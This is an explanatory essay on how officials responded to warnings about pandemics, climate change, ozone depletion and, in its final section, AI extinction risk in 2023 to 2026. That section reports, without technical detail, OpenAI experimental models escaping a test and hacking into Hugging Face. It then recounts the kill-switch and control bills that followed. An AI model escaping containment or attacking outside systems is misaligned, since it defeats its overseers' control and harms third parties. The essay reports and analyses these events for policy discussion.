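
Covid-19 showed that a coronavirus could cause a pandemic, and some officials changed their plans. The UK added broader disease scenarios to its risk assessment in 2022. In autumn 2025, nine years after Exercise Cygnus, it held Exercise Pegasus, a national exercise based on an imaginary enterovirus instead of influenza. Hallett wants a UK-wide exercise at least every three years, with the findings published within three months. She criticised the government's 2022 resilience plan. It was vague, some of its deadlines ran to 2030, and a senior official admitted that it came with no new money.

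In May 2025 the WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. It does not bind any country yet, because countries cannot sign or ratify it until they settle an annex on sharing pathogens and the vaccines and treatments developed from them, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains. Richer countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Poorer countries would then have to share their data with no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines.

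Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for an advocacy group in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that some delegations saw no reason to rush at the September 2026 talks on the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Negotiators now hope to finish by May 2027, more than seven years after Covid-19 began to spread, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The delay is due more to a dispute over who benefits than to a failure to imagine another pandemic.

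On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, citing its handling of Covid-19 among his reasons. The withdrawal took effect a year later. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth about $500 million. By then, a White House pandemic office that Congress had created in 2022 had also lost its staff.

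International funding remains far below what experts recommended. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparedness in poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from international sources. The Pandemic Fund, which governments set up that year to help fill the gap, raised about $2 billion in its first two years, or roughly a tenth of the estimated need over that time.

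## Climate warnings from 1965 to 1992

Unlike pandemic planners, who could count earlier pandemics, officials who received warnings about carbon dioxide had no earlier case of people warming the whole planet. Their evidence was physics, a few years of measurements and computer models that were still crude. Much of the advice survives in documents that scientists wrote for American presidents and Congress, so readers can compare what officials heard with what they did.

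### Johnson and Nixon

In November 1965 President Lyndon Johnson released *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a report on pollution by the President's Science Advisory Committee. Five scientists led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle wrote its appendix on carbon dioxide. Measurements in Hawaii and at the South Pole showed that the gas had increased by 1.36 per cent in five years, and that about half of what people emitted stayed in the air. The scientists expected the air to contain about 25 per cent more carbon dioxide in 2000 than in the nineteenth century. One calculation implied that this would warm the Earth's surface by 0.6 to 4°C, but they thought this estimate was probably too high, and wrote that nobody could yet predict the effects quantitatively. Between 1940 and 1960 the world had cooled by about 0.1°C, although more than 40 per cent of the increase in carbon dioxide from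 fossil fuels came in those years.

Their conclusions contained no proposal to burn less coal or oil. They recommended more measurement, and research into ways of cooling the Earth deliberately, such as scattering reflective particles over tropical oceans for perhaps $500 million a year. Johnson did not mention climate in his statement introducing the report. Carbon dioxide was one item on a long list, and many others seemed more pressing, according to the American Institute of Physics history *Government* (2026).

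The warning also reached the next administration. In September 1969 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Richard Nixon, wrote a memo, quoted by PBS, about a possible warming of 7°F and a rise in sea level of 10 feet. "Goodbye New York," he wrote. "Goodbye Washington, for that matter." The 7°F figure was the top of the range in the 1965 report, but Moynihan left out the scientists' doubts about it. *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970* describes a wide-ranging conversation in these years among scientists, White House staff and members of Congress. Officials had therefore heard the warning by 1970, so any failure came after they heard it.

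### Press's memo to Carter

In July 1977, the geophysicist Frank Press, President Jimmy Carter's science adviser, sent Carter a one-page memo titled *Release of Fossil CO2 and the Possibility of a Catastrophic Climate Change*. He wrote that carbon dioxide might reach 1.5 to 2 times its pre-industrial level within 60 years and warm the world by 0.5 to 5°C. He warned that the result could be catastrophic, with large-scale crop failures. The effects would become evident not long after 2000, he wrote, and by then it might be too late to switch fuels. But he also wrote that the state of knowledge "does not justify emergency action" to limit fossil fuels in the near term. He recommended more nuclear power, research on renewable energy and a national climate research programme.

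James Schlesinger, Carter's energy adviser and from August his energy secretary, added a note that he thought the policy implications were still "too uncertain" for the president to get involved, according to the Guardian article that Deceleration reprinted. Press wanted Carter to take carbon dioxide into account in his long-term energy strategy and Schlesinger did not, but neither proposed to restrict fossil fuels. Nor did *Energy and Climate* (1977), a National Academies report published that month. According to the report, climate might turn out to be the main limit on fossil fuels over the next few centuries, but its results "should lead neither to panic nor to complacency".

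Carter's administration acted on part of this advice. In 1978 Carter signed a law creating a national climate programme, though its office had little power and a budget of only a few million dollars. The Department of Energy set up its own programme to predict the costs of carbon dioxide "with sufficient confidence to permit policy decisions". One administrator wanted the data in less than a decade. Meanwhile Carter was trying to replace imported oil, partly with American coal. CleanTechnica's *The 1977 Climate Memo That Could Have Changed The Course Of History* (2022) quotes his aide Stuart Eizenstat on how oil security conflicted with acting on the climate.

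### The estimate of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees

In 1979 an environmental lobbyist, Rafe Pomerance, and a geophysicist, Gordon MacDonald, briefed officials in Washington about the danger of global warming. After they briefed Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, he asked the National Academy of Sciences whether computer models of the climate were reliable. A panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney concluded that the models were good enough to show that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C.

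Each doubling of carbon dioxide causes roughly the same amount of warming. If a doubling causes *S* degrees of warming, an increase in concentration from *C*₀ to *C* causes about *S* × log₂(*C*/*C*₀). A 25 per cent increase, which the 1965 scientists expected by 2000, would therefore cause about a third of the warming of a doubling, or 0.5 to 1.4°C on Charney's range.

That warming would not appear at once, because the oceans absorb heat slowly. The Charney report, published by the National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, states in its foreword, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." Laplace's rule gives false comfort here, because if the full effect of today's emissions takes decades to appear, officials should expect a quiet record whether or not the danger is real.

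Carter's officials debated whether to tax carbon or subsidise more fossil fuel. The revolution in Iran had cut off its oil exports, and drivers were queuing for petrol. The administration had already committed to coal and synthetic fuels, which would emit even more carbon dioxide. Officials also worried that "alarmist" statements could "panic" the public, so they said little and waited for further studies.

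### Two reports in one week

President Ronald Reagan's administration openly scorned environmental warnings and planned deep cuts to research on carbon dioxide. After the NASA scientist James Hansen published a study showing that the world was warming, the Department of Energy withdrew funding it had promised him, and he had to lay off five people. Hearings organised by Representative Al Gore and others embarrassed the administration into dropping the worst of the cuts.

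In October 1983 two official reports appeared three days apart. The first, from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), warned that substantial warming "may occur sooner than most of us would like to believe" and that the consequences could be catastrophic. It said that only a ban on coal would delay the warming much, and that a ban was politically and economically infeasible. The second, the National Research Council's *Changing climate*, which Congress had commissioned in 1980, found "reason for concern, but not panic" and recommended monitoring and research.

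The science in the two reports was mostly the same. The Academy's panel expected warming in the lower half of Charney's range and thought there would be time to respond. It pointed out that people already lived in every climate and moved easily between them. According to AIP, the panel overlooked Charney's point that the oceans would delay clear signs of warming. The EPA report gave more attention to how long it would take to change the world's energy supply.

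Reagan's administration attacked the EPA report as political, although the EPA was part of that administration. Officials who accept the more reassuring of two expert reports may be showing disconfirmation bias. But the National Academy of Sciences was a more prestigious adviser than the EPA, so an unbiased official might also have preferred the Academy's report.

### From the summer of 1988 to the convention

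Hansen testified to a Senate committee in June 1988, during a severe heat wave and drought. He was 99 per cent confident that the recent warming was a real trend, and told reporters that "the evidence is pretty strong that the greenhouse effect is here". One hot American summer is weak evidence about the global climate, but it brought his testimony far more coverage than earlier warnings had received. Members of Congress had already introduced several climate bills in 1987, and a carbon tax was under study before the summer began.

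During the 1988 presidential campaign, George H. W. Bush promised to use the "White House effect" against the greenhouse effect. After Bush took office, his chief of staff, John Sununu, a former engineering professor who was convinced he could prove global warming was not real, suppressed discussion of it. According to a leaked White House memo, the best way to deal with public concern was "to raise the many uncertainties".

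Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess the science. American officials who wanted action and those who wanted delay both supported a lengthy process, for opposite reasons. In June 1992 governments signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro. Industrialised countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the target was not binding, and American emissions kept rising.

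### What the advisers asked for

| Document | Warming expected | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Science advisers, 1965 | 0.6 to 4°C for 25% more carbon dioxide | Measurement, and research on reflecting sunlight |
| Press, 1977 | 0.5 to 5°C for 50 to 100% more | Research and nuclear power, but no emergency limits on fossil fuels |
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5°C for 100% more | A warning against waiting, but no energy policy |
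| EPA, 1983 | Substantial, perhaps soon | Early work on energy policy, by implication |
| Academy, 1983 | Lower half of Charney's range | Monitoring and research |

None of these advisers asked for immediate cuts in fossil fuels. Some scientists went further, including MacDonald, who called for carbon taxes in 1979. But until 1988, officials who chose research over restrictions were doing what most of the expert panels recommended, so it is hard to say they were discounting a warning. The advisers may have kept their advice mild partly because they knew what officials would accept. If so, following it is weaker evidence of good judgement.

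Low spending on climate research is the clearest sign before 1988 that officials gave the warnings too little weight, since they didn't need to be certain of the danger to fund research into it. In 1977 the Department of Energy wanted to raise its budget for the subject from $1.5 million to as much as $30 million a year. Large increases in federal funding followed, but they stopped in 1980. By one estimate, the Reagan administration spent less than $50 million a year on research directly about global warming, while Americans spent more than $400 billion a year on energy. Better knowledge of whether that energy supply would have to change was probably worth more than about 0.01% of its cost.

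### How hindsight changes the record

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people the same description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34 per cent, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. People told that the Gurkhas had won also gave a Gurkha victory a higher probability, so the effect does not depend on the reported outcome being true.

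Accounts of Press's memo are open to the same error. The headline of Pattee's (2022) Guardian article describes it as a memo that should have changed the world, and CleanTechnica's title is similar. Readers who know what followed will notice the word "catastrophic" in the memo more than its advice against emergency action.

Hindsight can also make old forecasts look more accurate than they were. The 1965 forecast was that carbon dioxide would rise by 14 to 30 per cent by 2000. An article posted by the Bay Planning Coalition (2015), a Californian business group, presents it as on target because the rise was 15.5 per cent. But that figure is measured from 1965, and the scientists were measuring from the nineteenth century. On their baseline the rise was about 30 per cent, at the top of their range. Moynihan's memo was less accurate. By 2000 the sea had risen by two or three inches since he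 wrote, not ten feet.

Officials in the 1970s also heard warnings of cooling. In 1972 several scientists wrote to Nixon that the next ice age might begin within their lifetimes, and a government panel reported in 1974 that a sudden freeze within a century was possible but unlikely. Most climate scientists probably thought warming more likely. Those who worried about warming were themselves divided, and officials in 1974 could not know which side would turn out to be right. AIP describes papers from the period in which some scientists called warming perhaps the largest problem humanity would face, while others wanted more research before expecting the worst.

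### Experience and description

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), Elke Weber, a psychologist then at Columbia University, tried to explain why expert warnings about the climate alarmed so few people. She argued that people take precautions when they feel worried, and that experiencing harm worries them more than reading statistics about it.

Her main experimental evidence comes from a card game. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other deck, 45 cards paid $10 and five paid nothing, so the average was also $9. Only 24 per cent of people who drew as many sample cards as they liked before choosing preferred the certain $9, compared with 72 per cent of those who saw the odds on a pie chart. Someone who samples ten cards from the second deck has a 35 per cent chance of never drawing one that pays nothing (0.9¹⁰), and people also give more weight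 to their latest draws. Someone who has lived through decades of ordinary weather is in much the same position.

The card game supports only part of her argument, because the people who learned the odds from a description were more cautious. On this evidence alone, an official who read Press's memo should have been wary. Weber replies that people have both kinds of information about the climate, and that feelings usually prevail when they conflict with analysis. Weber (2010), in *What shapes perceptions of climate change?*, adds that a slow change in average conditions is hard to detect from personal experience.

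Later research supports the card result better than the claim about climate. In 2018, Dirk Wulff and colleagues pooled more than 70,000 choices and confirmed that people choose differently after experience than after description, mainly because they sample too few cases to encounter the rare ones. In a British survey published in 2011, Alexa Spence and colleagues found that people who said they had been flooded were more concerned about climate change. But people who already worried about the climate may be more likely to report flooding. A 2019 review of 73 papers by Peter Howe and colleagues found only mixed evidence that weather changes opinions.

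Evan Herrnstadt and Erich Muehlegger examined votes in Congress from 2004 to 2011 and found that members were more likely to take the pro-environment side when their home state was having unusual weather. The members may have been reacting to their own experience of the weather or to their voters' concern.

Weber also describes a "finite pool of worry", in which greater concern about one risk reduces concern about others. Argentine farmers who received a bad seasonal forecast worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political risk had not changed. If officials behave the same way, the 1979 oil crisis could have reduced their concern about carbon dioxide as well as their willingness to pay to cut emissions. Later surveys in Britain by Darrick Evensen and colleagues counted against the idea, finding no matching fall in concern about climate change when Covid-19 became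 a large new worry.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that propelled hairspray and deodorant out of cans, were rising into the stratosphere. Sunlight would break them apart there and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. More people would then get skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone caused by CFCs.

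Congress passed a law restricting the chemicals in 1977, the year of Press's memo, and federal agencies banned most aerosol uses in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Officials could see this first ozone hole, but it was over a continent with almost no inhabitants, and governments acted, as they did on asteroid defence, before anyone could identify a victim.

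These decisions are hard to explain by psychology alone. The claim that spray deodorant was destroying the ozone layer had no precedent and sounded at least as strange as the claim that coal was warming the planet. Yet American politicians acted on the first claim and not the second, even though the same people were in office during the same years and faced the same elections. A defender of the psychological explanation can reply that ozone loss raised the risk of cancer, which is familiar and frightening, whereas a few degrees of warming sounds mild. Weber similarly notes that people may think they could escape climate change by moving from Miami to Vancouver.

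Cost is at least as good an explanation. Spray manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps, and many customers had already switched before the ban. CFCs in refrigerators and foam were harder to replace, and the United States left those uses largely alone until the Montreal Protocol. By then, chemical companies had found they could profit from substitutes. CFCs posed the same danger to ozone whichever product they came from, so the difference in treatment suggests that cost influenced the decision.

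### The four notions and the climate record

Normalcy bias would make officials doubt that the climate could change much, and some, including Schlesinger and Sununu, did doubt it. But a government scientist remarked in the 1980s that many in Congress had "for the most part accepted the potential Doomsday scenarios", and Congress still passed no limits on emissions. The Academy's 1983 panel showed something closer to this bias when it treated a change to the whole planet as though it were a series of familiar moves from one climate to another. Its members were advisers, so if they did make this mistake, they passed it on to officials with the Academy's authority.

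Officials showed little sign of the absurdity heuristic. Moynihan joked that he had "no data on Seattle", but he did so in a memo urging the administration to get involved. Ridicule fell mostly on the people giving the warning. In 1981 the Washington Post explained that concern had spread beyond the "sandals and granola crowd".

Scope insensitivity is harder to test because officials had no agreed estimate of the harm. From 1972 to 1992 the White House budget office also told agencies to discount most future costs and benefits by 10 per cent a year, which made distant harm look small. At that rate, $1 trillion of damage a century away is worth about $73 million today ($1 trillion divided by 1.1¹⁰⁰). At 3 per cent, it is worth about $52 billion. An official could be fully sensitive to the size of a disaster and still ignore it by following the rule. Whether governments should discount harm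 to later generations so heavily is a moral question as well as an economic one.

Short electoral horizons fit the record best. A scientist recalled telling an official about a 1979 report and saying that the problems might arrive in fifty years. The official replied, "Get back to me in forty-nine." This is one person's memory of an unnamed official, but Bush's conduct also fits this explanation. He made a promise when voters were worried about the heat and dropped it when keeping it would have imposed costs before the next election. The explanation is also consistent with general evidence that voters seldom reward prevention.

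### Cost, opposition, uncertainty and distance

Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and even Press thought the world could not replace them quickly. An official in 1979 who believed everything in the Charney report could still reasonably have rejected a ban on coal because of its cost. Cost is a weaker excuse for neglecting cheaper steps. In 1991 an Academy panel listed 58 policies, and some of them, such as more efficient lighting, would have paid for themselves even if the climate never changed.

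Organised opposition affected climate policy mostly after 1988. Energy companies had followed the subject since the 1970s, but the Global Climate Coalition, the main industry lobby against limits on emissions, was founded in 1989, too late to explain what Johnson or Carter did. It helps explain why American policy hardly changed after the public became worried, because it gave journalists and members of Congress reasons for doubt. Officials who repeated those doubts to protect an industry were not making an error of judgement.

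Scientists were uncertain how much warming to expect, but this did not clearly favour waiting. If damage grows with the square of the warming, uncertainty raises the expected damage. Equal chances of 1.5 and 4.5°C give an average of 11.25 units ((1.5² + 4.5²)/2), compared with 9 units if 3°C were certain. Officials also had no good reason to expect a precise answer soon. The IPCC's first report, published in 1990, still gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

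The remaining difference from ozone is who benefits from acting. Cass Sunstein, in a 2007 comparison of the two problems, cited EPA estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits to Americans would have been about $1.4 trillion, so a president who cared only about his own citizens had reason to act alone. With carbon dioxide, a country that cuts emissions pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to foreigners and to people not yet born. If a fifth of the benefit stayed at home, spending $1 billion to prevent $3 billion of damage worldwide would leave the country $400 million worse off. A government could refuse to spend the money without misjudging the danger, although the rest of the world would be worse off.

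## Officials and AI extinction warnings, 2023 to 2026

Most scientists who advised American presidents about the climate before 1988 thought there was time for more research, whereas many people who warned officials about AI after 2023 thought there was very little time. Some of those warning about AI worked for the companies building it. The best evidence of how officials reacted in private comes from campaigners who briefed them between 2023 and 2025. In 2026, three events in eight weeks gave officials new reasons to listen, and the public record shows what they did after each.

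### Briefings in Washington

In May and June 2023, a campaigner who uses the name Orpheus held 50 to 70 meetings about AI with congressional staff. Orpheus was working on projects for the Center for AI Safety and had helped draft its statement on extinction, which came out during those weeks. Orpheus and hath discuss the meetings in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*.

Most staff had no firm opinion, although Orpheus had expected them to dismiss extinction as science fiction. Many found it plausible that AI could threaten global security, and some said they were worried about something like Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Two months earlier, people in the White House briefing room had laughed at a similar idea. These were different people, but the contrast suggests that some of the public laughter came from embarrassment,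 which matters less in a private meeting.

The staff did almost nothing with the warning. A typical staff member had many other priorities, was grateful to meet someone who could explain AI, and was glad that somebody else was thinking about extinction. About a tenth of the offices were considering writing or helping to write a bill on AI. Orpheus counted roughly four staff members who cared a lot about extinction and could help advance a bill.

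Of the four notions, scope insensitivity fits these meetings best, because someone who believes that everyone might die and still treats this as one item among a hundred is hardly responding to the number of lives at stake. However, most of the staff held fairly junior posts, so they could pass on a warning but not act on it. Leaving a problem to a specialist is also sensible if a specialist is dealing with it. Orpheus had the impression that hardly anyone was, which makes the staff's relief look more like the calm of the people in the smoky-room experiment.

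Orpheus points out that staff are supposed to be polite to visitors and would not have called a meeting a waste of time. The people who answered a mass email about AI were probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Orpheus also listed loss of control over AI among other dangers and seldom made it the main subject, so staff who agreed that AI could threaten global security had not necessarily agreed that it could kill everyone.

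### Briefings in Britain

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, Leticia García Martínez, policy adviser at ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, briefed more than 70 British politicians on the risk of extinction from AI. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three publicly backed a campaign statement that acknowledged concern about extinction and called for regulation of the most advanced systems. People had initially told the group that no lawmaker would support such strong wording.

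One in three of 70 is about 23 people. The five chambers together have roughly 1,700 members, so if nobody else would have signed, support was a little over 1 per cent. Actual support was probably between that and a third, because politicians who accept a briefing from a campaign group are likely to be more sympathetic than those who ignore it. García Martínez also had an interest in showing that her approach worked. Still, signing in public carries some risk of ridicule, so it is better evidence of support than polite remarks at a meeting.

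She found that it mattered who seemed to be making the claim. She expected people to ask for proof if she said herself that AI could cause extinction, so she began with the 2023 statement and let them read the list of signatories. Some were surprised, and a few remarked on a famous name such as Bill Gates. The list contained no technical evidence, but it showed politicians who feared looking foolish that respected people shared the concern. It also gave non-specialists a fair reason to think the claim more likely. Some politicians replied that the company heads who had signed were exaggerating to attract investment, which she considered a reasonable concern.

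One parliamentarian objected that if an AI system posed unacceptable risks, the company's board would stop it, adding, "That is what boards are for!" This is the clearest sign of normalcy bias in the briefings, because the speaker assumed that an ordinary safeguard would work against a danger it had never faced. The claim can also be checked. Boards do sometimes stop dangerous projects, but they answer to shareholders, and a board that thinks a rival will build the same system anyway has less reason to stop its own company.

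A staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She says this view was relatively common. People who held it were judging future systems by the one they had tried, like the flood-plain residents who treated the largest flood they had seen as the limit. Others believed the warning but despaired of acting on it, because governments had not even managed to remove suicide videos from the internet. None of the four notions explains this doubt about the remedy.

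Many politicians had hardly heard the warning. About 80 to 85 per cent of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords had none. Technology companies had lobbied several of the politicians about AI's benefits, but few people had talked to them about its risks.

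At least one senior minister had heard the warnings. At the Munich Security Conference in 2025, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that governments had to avoid it at all costs. A minister who was afraid of ridicule would probably not have chosen that audience. But proposing a law is a harder test for an official than giving a speech.

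### How Ted Lieu changed his mind

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, did eventually propose one. His views are unusually easy to follow because he has written and spoken about AI since January 2023. Lieu (2023), in *I’m a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*, gave examples of harm that had already happened, including a pile-up in a San Francisco tunnel after a Tesla's self-driving feature apparently malfunctioned, and facial recognition that is less accurate for people with darker skin. He did not mention extinction. He wanted a commission to work out how a federal AI agency should operate, because he thought Congress would refuse to create the agency in a single step. Four months later he signed the statement on extinction.

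By 2024 Lieu was co-chair of a House task force on AI and sounded much less alarmed. He told a reporter that fear of the most advanced models was not enough basis for a law, and that he would need to know what threat or harm Congress was trying to stop. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the task force, said that his colleagues had become more realistic about AI and that its dangers did not include "an army of evil robots".

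Lieu's question was fair for a legislator, because the statement he had signed did not explain how extinction would happen and so gave him nothing to write into a bill. Obernolte's remark is closer to the absurdity heuristic. He rejected a scene from a film, but people can worry about losing control of AI without believing in robot armies.

Both men had changed their positions by the summer of 2026. In June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill on advanced AI. Lieu and two fellow Democrats thought it was too weak, writing in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *HOUSE AI COMMISSION JOINT STATEMENT ON PROPOSED DISCUSSION DRAFT ON AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". On 15 July Lieu told an interviewer that he was "still freaked out by AI", which had advanced much faster than he had thought possible, according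 to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026).

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its experimental models had escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts and shares AI models. Two days later Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a slowdown or shutdown. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the breach as proof that the danger was "no longer theoretical". It also cites the Commerce Department's earlier use of an export law to shut down two Anthropic models that were very good at hacking. The announcement mentions extinction only once, in a supporting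 quotation from ControlAI.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if an operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. They could pay up to $2 million a day for violations, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

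The bill might not cover the breach Lieu cited. It applies to systems that a company offers to other people. It also excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning exercises in which a company deliberately provokes dangerous behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

The dates do not support the view that only a vivid incident could move Lieu. He was demanding a stronger bill seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure and said he was alarmed six days before it. He had probably also started writing his bill before the disclosure, since two days is very little time to write one. He gave the speed of technical progress as his reason, which is consistent with following the evidence. The breach then provided what he had asked for in 2024, a specific harm that a law could address. It killed nobody and is weak evidence about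 extinction, but Lieu's bill was about shutting systems down and did not depend on the claim that AI could cause extinction.

Obernolte changed in the same direction, and he too had started before the breach. In 2024 he had opposed requiring companies to get a licence for advanced AI. He and Trahan developed the FRONTIER Act from their June draft and introduced it on 23 July. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

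### Worry in Congress before the breach

Other members were uneasy well before July. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee's discussion with AI executives and academics on 16 April. Anthropic had recently restricted its Mythos model to selected customers because it appeared able to break into major institutions. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

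Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but he wanted the government to pay for serious research on AI safety. Nobody seems to have laughed. Crane's colleagues also asked about fake pornography, energy use, chatbots in government offices and how to attract AI firms to their districts. A Republican could now ask about extinction in a committee room, three years after Senator Blumenthal had steered Sam Altman from the survival of humanity to job losses, but the subject still competed for attention with members' other questions about AI.

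### Three events in eight weeks

In the summer of 2026, officials faced a dangerous incident, then a warning from AI industry insiders, then a request from the industry's leaders to slow down. Each bears on a different explanation of why officials had done so little. If they doubted the danger because nothing like it had happened, the incident should have changed their minds. If they feared sounding ridiculous or distrusted outside campaigners, they should have responded to the insiders. If they were deferring to companies that wanted no interference, they should have responded when the companies changed their position.

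| Event in 2026 | What officials did next |
|---|---|
| 21 July: OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face | 23 July: House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |
| 8 September: a former Anthropic researcher warns of extinction | By 11 September: dozens of members of Congress have called for urgent action |
| 12 September: Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower progress, and his main rivals agree | 13 and 14 September: the Speaker and the president reject emergency limits, and House Democrats ask for a delay to the recess |

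Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic after four months and given up his shares in the company, wrote on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that current employees, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, agreed with him.

The reaction was much broader than in July. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television, "This is scary stuff." On 9 September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal sent letters to Altman about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had disclosed the attack seven weeks earlier, and Coxon had posted his warning the day before. The timing suggests that the warning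 revived interest in the breach, though Hawley's investigation was already under way when he wrote to Altman.

Others had made similar claims before Coxon. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed one in 2023, and in 2025 García Martínez was telling British politicians about employees who had been willing to give up millions of dollars to speak out. Someone who gives up money to make a claim probably believes it, which makes a marketing ploy less likely but doesn't show that the claim is true. Policy adviser Sam Silverman said most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. If so, much of the earlier neglect happened because politicians had not heard the warning.

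Cruz was frightened by the warning, but in the same week he was also suspicious of its source. He and David Sacks, who had been President Trump's chief adviser on AI, shared posts questioning whether Coxon was working with liberal non-profits. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

Members announced many proposals after 8 September, but several were older. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced on 3 September that they would propose a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Lieu had already discussed a special House committee on AI with Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was revising a bill that she and John Thune, now the Republican leader of the Senate, had first introduced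 in 2023. Coxon's warning drew attention to these plans, much as the comet that struck Jupiter had done for the asteroid search.

The breach had more influence on the bills' contents. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler cited it on 9 September when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct a federal agency to write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Most of the other proposals concerned shutdown powers, audits and incident reports. Only Sanders and Casar proposed something on the scale of the danger Coxon described.

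These events are not a clean experiment, because the second and third came four days apart and members who responded in September already knew about the breach. Calling for action on X is also much easier for a politician than sponsoring a bill. The sequence does count against the idea that Congress needed a first occurrence before it would take AI seriously, since some members were worried in April and Congress still passed no law after July. But although the breach was the first known case of an AI system attacking another company on such a scale, it was nothing like a catastrophe.

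It also allowed for both lessons that people draw from near misses. Lieu saw a system out of control, while Adam Thierer, an analyst quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), saw one that had done roughly what its makers told it to do.

### Johnson's case against haste

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published his call for slower progress on 12 September. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, responded on television the next day.

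Johnson said the companies were responsible for making their products safe and were free to slow down if they wanted to. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that he argued Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" and said, "It's got to be done right". TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* quotes him as saying, "We don't need everybody to panic right now", and reports that he wanted to handle AI as the country had handled earlier technologies.

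That last remark is the closest any leading official came to explicitly expressing normalcy bias. People who warn of extinction say AI is different because no earlier machine could act against its makers' wishes. Johnson did not explain why he disagreed, but he was answering a question about policy, and people often refer to the past to sound calm.

His argument about haste is stronger. The Kill Switch Act, which appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure, might not apply to the incident that prompted so much support for it. A law with a larger mistake could do harm for years. The risk of waiting depends on how likely the disaster is. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, waiting about three and a half months, from mid-September until the next Congress starts in January, carries a risk of about 0.3 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, it carries about 3 per cent. A new law would remove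 only part of that risk, so someone with the lower estimate could reasonably prefer a better bill in January. Someone with the higher estimate would need to be very confident that the extra time would improve the law.

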